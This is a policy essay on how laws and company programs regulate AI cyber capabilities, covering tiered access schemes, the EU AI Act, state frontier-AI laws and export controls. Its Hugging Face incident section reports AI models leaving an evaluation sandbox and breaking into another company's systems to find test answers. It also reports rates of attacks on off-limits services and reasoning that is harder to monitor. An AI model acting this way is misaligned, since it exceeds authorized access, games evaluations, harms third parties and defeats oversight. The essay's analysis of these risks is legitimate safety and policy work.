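AI companies already use both model ratings and rules about use. In the first version of the program described in *Trusted access for cyber*, OpenAI used automated monitors to look for suspicious activity and invited some security teams to apply for more permissive models. By April 2026, the company was focusing less on restricting what models can do and more on verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

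Daybreak now has two tiers. Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code and investigating incidents. Red is for work that resembles an attack, such as testing whether a client's network can be broken into with permission. The help page, combined with OpenAI's ratings, gives this picture:

| Model | Rating | Ordinary users | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
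| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | Standard safeguards | Standard, unless the organization also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | High | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Critical | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

The model's rating affects what a customer can get from it. A Blue customer gets fewer refusals from Sol but generally not from the Astra models, which OpenAI rates Critical. But access can also differ between models with the same rating. Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber are both rated High, but only Sol is open to the public, because GPT-5.6-Cyber completes about 60 times as many of the advanced requests. A regulator who saw only their shared rating would learn very little about what a customer can get from each model.

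GPT-6 Cyber, released by OpenAI on November 5, has the strictest conditions. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents it as a model for finding and confirming exploitable flaws within limits that researchers set. Shao reports that researchers used it to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on many servers, and that 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. An attacker would already need some access to the machine to use these exploits. Irregular found the model broadly comparable to Astra but stronger on long tasks with many steps. Neither model got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own tests.

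So the missing refusals probably justify the extra conditions as much as the extra skill does. A customer needs separate approval, OpenAI has to verify the customer's security setup, and API requests must come from approved networks by default. These conditions apply to the system around the model, including who runs it and where. OpenAI didn't have to rate the customer's system to impose them.

Much of the rest is still advice. In August OpenAI required individual Daybreak users to adopt hardware security keys, which make accounts harder to steal, but it only recommended isolating agents and defining which systems they may access. A careless customer could follow every binding rule and still give an agent far too much access.

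Other companies have similar programs. Shao reports that Google's Fairwind Program gives vetted defenders the Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic now has three access tiers, and Glasswing's existing members move into the one named Specialized Access. Anthropic had explained in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that, to its knowledge, no developer yet had the safeguards needed for general release of such a model. The tiers let it give defenders access in the meantime.

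They have a drawback, since somebody has to decide who counts as a defender. Individuals can't apply for Daybreak Red, even though a skilled volunteer who maintains an important library may have more use for it than a large company does.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during a cyber evaluation, OpenAI's models left the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test answers. OpenAI (2026) says the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it had never intended to release.

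OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for the evaluation and left off the filters that protect its products. This made sense, because evaluators can't see what a model can do if it keeps refusing. But it means a thorough test creates a system that may be more dangerous than anything the company sells, and creates it before anyone knows the model's rating.

A threshold that triggers safeguards only at release would have missed this. The prototype was never going to be released, and Sol was already rated High. The difference between Sol in a product and Sol in this test was the setup, including the missing safeguards and what the models could reach. That is good evidence for rules about whole systems, particularly their permissions.

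A threshold on whole systems may still need to account for the model's behavior. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded in its August technical report that alignment, meaning whether the models behave as intended, had failed as much as security had, and that the behavior had first appeared in its research environment more than two months earlier. OpenAI then trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within its assignment and tested it on a difficult task surrounded by services that were easy to break into but off limits. Without any safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked one of these services in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, Riley reports. With the instructions, OpenAI saw no attacks.

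The target's defenses mattered too. Hugging Face's security team and its own agents detected the intrusion and stopped it. Before OpenAI's staff got in touch, they had begun using open-source models to reconstruct what happened. A rule that kept capable open-weight models away from everyone would also have kept Hugging Face from using them.

### A model rating that triggers duties on systems

The incident and Astra's possible Critical rating led OpenAI to adopt something close to a mixed rule for its own research. OpenAI requires its strictest security controls for any work that involves Astra or a cyber model, and for all other cyber-related work. Either a model's rating or cyber-related work with any model can therefore trigger the controls. These controls apply to the environment around the model and include stronger isolation for model-written code and networks designed so that one breach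 isn't enough to reach the internet. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* also lists tighter control over who can access the weights.

Daybreak applies a similar idea to customers. OpenAI rates the model, then the customer's identity, network and purpose determine which safeguards apply. OpenAI's cybersecurity action plan lists stronger security around frontier cyber capabilities and "visibility and control in deployment" as separate goals. This fits the division between rating the model and choosing safeguards, but the goals are program headings rather than a worked-out rule.

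Anthropic's threshold for a different danger, misaligned AI, similarly depends partly on what a system can access. Under the proposed Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model, policies would determine which customers get access at each level of capability. None of these approaches requires a score for every combination of model and scaffold.

An obvious general rule would have three parts. First, the developer would rate each model using the strongest scaffolds it could find. Second, if the model reached the threshold, anyone who deployed it with tools would have to control permissions, keep records and watch for misuse. Third, a deployer whose system did something the developer's tests had missed would have to report it, so that the developer could rate the model again. OpenAI and Anthropic have parts of the first two. The main weakness of this arrangement is that a model wrongly rated as safe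 triggers no duties. Reporting would help with this, but only if it also covered models rated below the threshold.

Monitoring may also become less reliable. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor through its written reasoning under some adversarial conditions. OpenAI's newer monitors also inspect the model's internal activity, which a customer who rents the model can't do. Some system-level duties therefore have to stay with the model's developer.

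A mixed rule would work well for hosted models, where a developer can refuse service to a deployer who ignores it. It would do little about fuzzers unless activity alone could trigger it, as it can at OpenAI. Outside a single company, that trigger would mean regulating most security research. With open-weight models, only law-abiding companies would follow the rule. The developer's decision to publish the weights is the last one that affects everybody, so it has to include the largest allowance for better scaffolds.

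## What existing laws regulate: the model, the system or the company

Suppose a security firm with twenty employees rents a frontier model and connects it to the firm's own fuzzers and scaffold. The system finds zero-days, writes exploits for them, and outperforms everything the model's developer tried in testing. The firm sells it to companies that want their software checked. A threshold on models could easily miss this system, so it is a good test case for whether the law already covers whole systems.

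Ordinary hacking laws apply to the firm only if it breaks into computers without permission. The newer laws on advanced AI put their heaviest duties on whoever trained the model. Older export controls can apply to the firm because they depend on what its tools do.

### The EU's separate rules for models and systems

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for models and systems. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as content or decisions. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. A firm that builds a model into its own AI system is a "downstream provider".

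The duties for a system depend mostly on its purpose. The Act bans a few practices and puts its heaviest system duties on "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants. Searching software for flaws isn't a high-risk use. Safety components of critical infrastructure are high-risk, but the Act's recitals exclude components used only for cybersecurity. So the firm has few duties under the system rules, however capable its system is.

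Under the rules for models, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters reaches the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

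The European Commission's *Article 51*, with amendments up to July 27, 2026, keeps this figure, but the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes it as under review. Experts who drafted the EU's safety code, quoted in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *AI Act Documents*, had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be covered and warned that the threshold might not stay suitable for long.

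A developer whose model crosses the 10^25 threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model isn't among the most capable. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Act's criteria for this include the tools the model can use, so the Commission can consider more than the model's weights.

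The computing threshold counts only training compute, so adding a scaffold doesn't affect whether a model meets it. Davidson and colleagues found that some improvements made after training raised performance as much as a twentyfold increase in training compute would. A model trained with 10^24 operations could therefore perform, on some tasks, like one trained with 2 × 10^25, twice the EU threshold, but its legal count would still be 10^24.

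The firm could become the provider of a model by modifying the one it rents, but under the Commission's guidelines the modification has to use more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training. Fine-tuning typically uses less than 1%, far below the threshold, and adding a scaffold doesn't count because it involves no training.

### What Europe asks of the model's developer

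The Act requires much more of the developer, which must evaluate the model and reduce risks from the model's development, sale or use (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*). Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose safety chapter Samwald, Bengio and colleagues published in 2025.

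The Code applies to models "and not AI systems". But it tells developers to consider the software around the model and the computing power available when it runs, as far as they can foresee these. Its glossary also counts "versions with access to different tools" as versions of the same model. An assessment has to cover all the versions that together create the risk, so what the Code calls a model often includes part of a scaffold.

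Cyber offence, which the Code defines as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, is one of four risks that every signatory has to assess. The Code's examples of how this could happen list automated flaw discovery and exploit generation separately, whereas OpenAI's High threshold requires both. A signatory therefore has a reason to test for flaw discovery, the skill that AIxCC measured, even if the model can't yet write exploits.

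The Code also sets two minimum standards for elicitation. Evaluators have to match the skill of the attackers they are worried about, and give the model scaffolds and tools like those it will have in use. They should base the scaffolds and tools on planned products and on any systems they know of that already use similar models. If our firm's system is well known, the developer of the next model should test that model in an equivalent system.

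This is close to rating a model by the best result any available scaffold could give, except that the Code doesn't set a budget. It suggests that 20 business days is enough for most evaluations, while the AIxCC finalists had two years. Elsewhere, though, the Code requires developers to protect their weights against a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Evaluators could assume the same attacker when choosing scaffolds. The €1 million is more than any AIxCC team could spend in the final but less than the $2 million each received beforehand.

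Developers also have to leave a safety margin for weak elicitation and for improvements after the test. A developer may have to update its risk report if the model gains new tools, more computing power or a materially different role in AI systems, or if evaluation methods improve. The Code suggests watching software repositories and public leaderboards, which would help a developer notice new scaffolds.

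The Commission set August 2, 2026, as the date it would start enforcing these duties with fines. Providers of models sold in the EU before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. These models include o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and the others that the AIxCC finalists used most.

### How OpenAI turned legal duties into tiers

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is the company's safety framework under California law and a public summary of its European one. Its lowest cyber tier covers help that is no better than public resources, or material technical help with known methods of attack. The upper two tiers largely repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds, though the second tier specifically mentions substantial help to small organizations.

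OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI doesn't explain why it uses nearly the same capability thresholds for both, even though the dollar amounts differ by a factor of more than 100.

The summary is also narrower than the Code in a way that matters for scaffolds. Under the Code, a report may need updating when a model's "integrations into AI systems" change. OpenAI's example covers only "integrations into OpenAI's systems", which would leave out our firm.

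The other difference is when a developer can skip the six-monthly update. The Code allows this if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (which include access to tools and computing power) haven't changed. OpenAI mentions only capabilities in its summary, so a much better third-party scaffold might require an update under the Code but not under the summary. The unpublished version that OpenAI gives the EU may follow the Code more closely.

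The Code requires at least one risk tier that the model hasn't reached. Astra's Critical rating corresponds to the third and highest tier in OpenAI's framework, so there is no tier above it unless the unpublished version has a fourth.

### California and New York count training, then revenue

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the codified version (New York State Senate, 2026). The two laws share most of their definitions (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025; New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

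Both define an "artificial intelligence model" as a "machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs, which is almost exactly the EU's definition of an AI *system*. On that definition alone, our firm's product might count as a model. But a *frontier model* must also be a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. The count includes operations used to fine-tune or otherwise modify an earlier model, but not those used to run the model.

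A *frontier developer* is someone who has used that much computing power to train a frontier model, or intends to, so a firm that builds only scaffolds isn't one. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) advises companies that fine-tune or materially modify frontier models to check whether the law covers them. A small amount of fine-tuning probably wouldn't make a company a frontier developer, because the definition depends on how much computing power the company itself has used.

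The most demanding duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, including affiliates. They must publish a safety framework that describes their capability thresholds, and comply with it. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic information about their models and report serious incidents.

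Neither California nor New York sets the thresholds. If OpenAI decided to rate whole systems, it would be legally bound by that decision, as it is now by its ratings of models. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $3 million for repeat violations. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue.

Lawmakers chose to leave smaller companies out of SB 53. According to the California State Assembly, they narrowed the bill to exclude general-purpose models below the computing threshold and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million. The bill acknowledges that smaller companies' models may become dangerous and need further legislation. Each year, California's Department of Technology will recommend updates to the definitions of frontier models and developers, but it is not required to consider scaffolds.

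The original version of New York's law also covered models trained on a frontier model's outputs and banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Lawmakers removed both provisions in March 2026.

### Harm from a model combined with other software

The state laws' definition of catastrophic risk does include some harm caused by systems built on a model. A developer "deploys" a frontier model when it makes the model available to others for use, copying or "combination with other software". Harm caused by such a combination is excluded if the model "did not materially contribute" to it. If the model did contribute materially, the harm isn't excluded just because someone else built the scaffold. A large developer therefore has to consider systems like our firm's when it assesses its model.

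This is similar to OpenAI's rule that a danger has to be "net new", and it is just as hard to apply. The Gondar experiment would be an easy case, because the whole system proved far more flaws than its fuzzer did alone. But if a model's work overlapped with the rest of a system, as the fuzzer's did in FuzzingBrain V2, experts could disagree about whether the model's contribution was large or negligible. Neither law specifies how a court should measure that contribution.

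The cyber part of the definition is also narrow. It covers only cyberattacks that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A model that coaches a novice through an equally destructive attack may not qualify, although company thresholds usually cover that kind of help. In the campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the AI did most of the work, and lawyers could argue over whether the people who did the rest provided meaningful oversight.

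California may not require developers to report even a serious break-in, because most of its categories of "critical safety incident" require death, injury or catastrophic damage. The Hugging Face incident would probably count only if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The EU's Code is stricter and gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model.

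A federal law could replace the state rules. A draft from two House members would freeze state AI laws for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The draft's own rules for frontier models closely follow those in California and New York, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, so it probably wouldn't cover our firm either. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed but thinks it would be harmful overall because it would override state laws.

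### Export controls that do cover the tools

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about forty countries on exports of weapons and of technology with both civilian and military uses. It isn't a treaty, and each country writes its own rules. In December 2013 the members added tools for "intrusion software" to the list of controlled exports, partly because companies were selling surveillance products to repressive governments.

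The controls defined intrusion software as software that evades monitoring or defeats a computer's protections. It also had to extract or change data, or divert a program so that it followed outside instructions. The controls applied to the systems designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and to the technology for developing it, but not to intrusion software itself.

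This regulates systems by function. It can cover a tool with no neural network, and the amount of computing power used in training doesn't matter. The definition would probably exclude the AIxCC systems, since they only had to make programs fail. It would probably cover a system that wrote exploits able to defeat a computer's protections and take control of a program. A system threshold would be easiest on defenders if it drew roughly the same line between finding flaws and exploiting them.

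Security researchers objected strongly when the United States proposed its version in 2015. The proposal required licenses for exports to every country except Canada, and officials would normally have refused them for products with zero-day capabilities. Researchers often prove that a flaw is real by sending an exploit to a colleague or software maintainer, who may live abroad. Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licenses, because the rules could cover emails and bug reports. Sergey Bratus and colleagues had argued in 2014 that the definition described ordinary methods of security research, including automated exploit generation.

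In 2015 HP withdrew from a hacking contest in Japan because it wasn't sure it could legally handle the exploits.

The United States dropped its proposal and went back to the other members. In December 2017, the members exempted some software updates and technology exchanged for *vulnerability disclosure* (reporting flaws to people who can fix them) or for responding to cyber incidents. They also changed the broad wording about operating and communicating with intrusion software to "command and control". The United States adopted controls in 2021, with an exception that allows many exports without a license. The exception doesn't apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tools on a computer without its owner's permission.

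Our firm would have to check these rules before selling its exploit-writing system abroad. It wouldn't have to measure how capable the system is, and a crude tool can need a license just as an excellent one can. The controls also exclude software that is already public. If the firm published its scaffold, as DARPA required the AIxCC finalists to do, anyone could download it.

The members took four years to exempt routine defensive work, even though they meant to control a fairly specific kind of product. A threshold for all systems with strong cyber capability would need similar exemptions from the start.

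### Regulating the company instead

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) that rules for frontier AI should apply to the large companies that develop it, instead of depending on the features of each model. The trigger could be how much a company spends on AI research and development.

One reason to regulate the whole company is that training compute has become a less reliable measure of what a model can do, partly because models now gain ability by using more computing power when they run. The dangers also depend on how a company behaves, including how it protects its secrets and uses its models internally. A regulator that supervised the whole company could examine all of this without first deciding where a model ends and a system begins.

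The Hugging Face incident is the best argument for regulating the whole company, because it began inside OpenAI, whose Frontier Governance Framework covers internal use only in some cases. A company-wide rule could cover every prototype and scaffold inside the company. It could also cover large security companies that spend heavily on AI but don't train frontier models. The California and New York laws leave those companies out.

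But it would miss our firm. The AIxCC finalists could spend at most $135,000 each in the final, so a spending trigger low enough to catch similar teams would also catch many ordinary businesses. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately spare small companies because they expect the gravest new dangers to come from the frontier. That reasoning is more convincing for training new models than for scaffolds, which a small team can build.

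A regulator could still reach the firm indirectly by requiring large developers to check who rents their models and what those customers build. California already combines the two approaches, since its main duties apply only to large companies that develop frontier models.

### What the firm would have to do

The firm would face very different duties under each regime:

| Regime | What triggers the main duties | Our firm | The model's developer |
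|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for systems | Mostly the system's purpose | Few duties | Few duties, unless it sells a system for a high-risk use |
| EU rules for models | Advanced capability, presumed above 10^25 operations | Not covered | Has to assess and reduce risks, including foreseeable uses |
| California and New York | More than 10^26 operations, then revenue above $500 million | Not covered | Has to follow its own published framework |
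| Wassenaar | Export of tools for intrusion software | May need a license | Probably not covered by this control for a general-purpose model |
| Regulation of companies (proposed) | Size, such as research spending | Too small | Covered as a whole company |

None of these regimes requires the firm to tell the developer, or anyone else, that its system outperformed the developer's test results. The EU's Code calls on developers to help customers report serious incidents, but a strong test result isn't an incident. The developer might learn of the result from the firm's advertising, since a company selling a tool that finds software flaws has a reason to publicize how well it works, but a firm that wanted to keep its advantage could legally say nothing.

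If the firm replaced the rented model with an open-weight one, no supplier would supervise the firm any longer, although the EU's duties for models with systemic risk still apply to developers that publish their weights. Export controls would be the only rules that still applied directly to the system's ability to write exploits, and they would apply only if the firm sent the system abroad.
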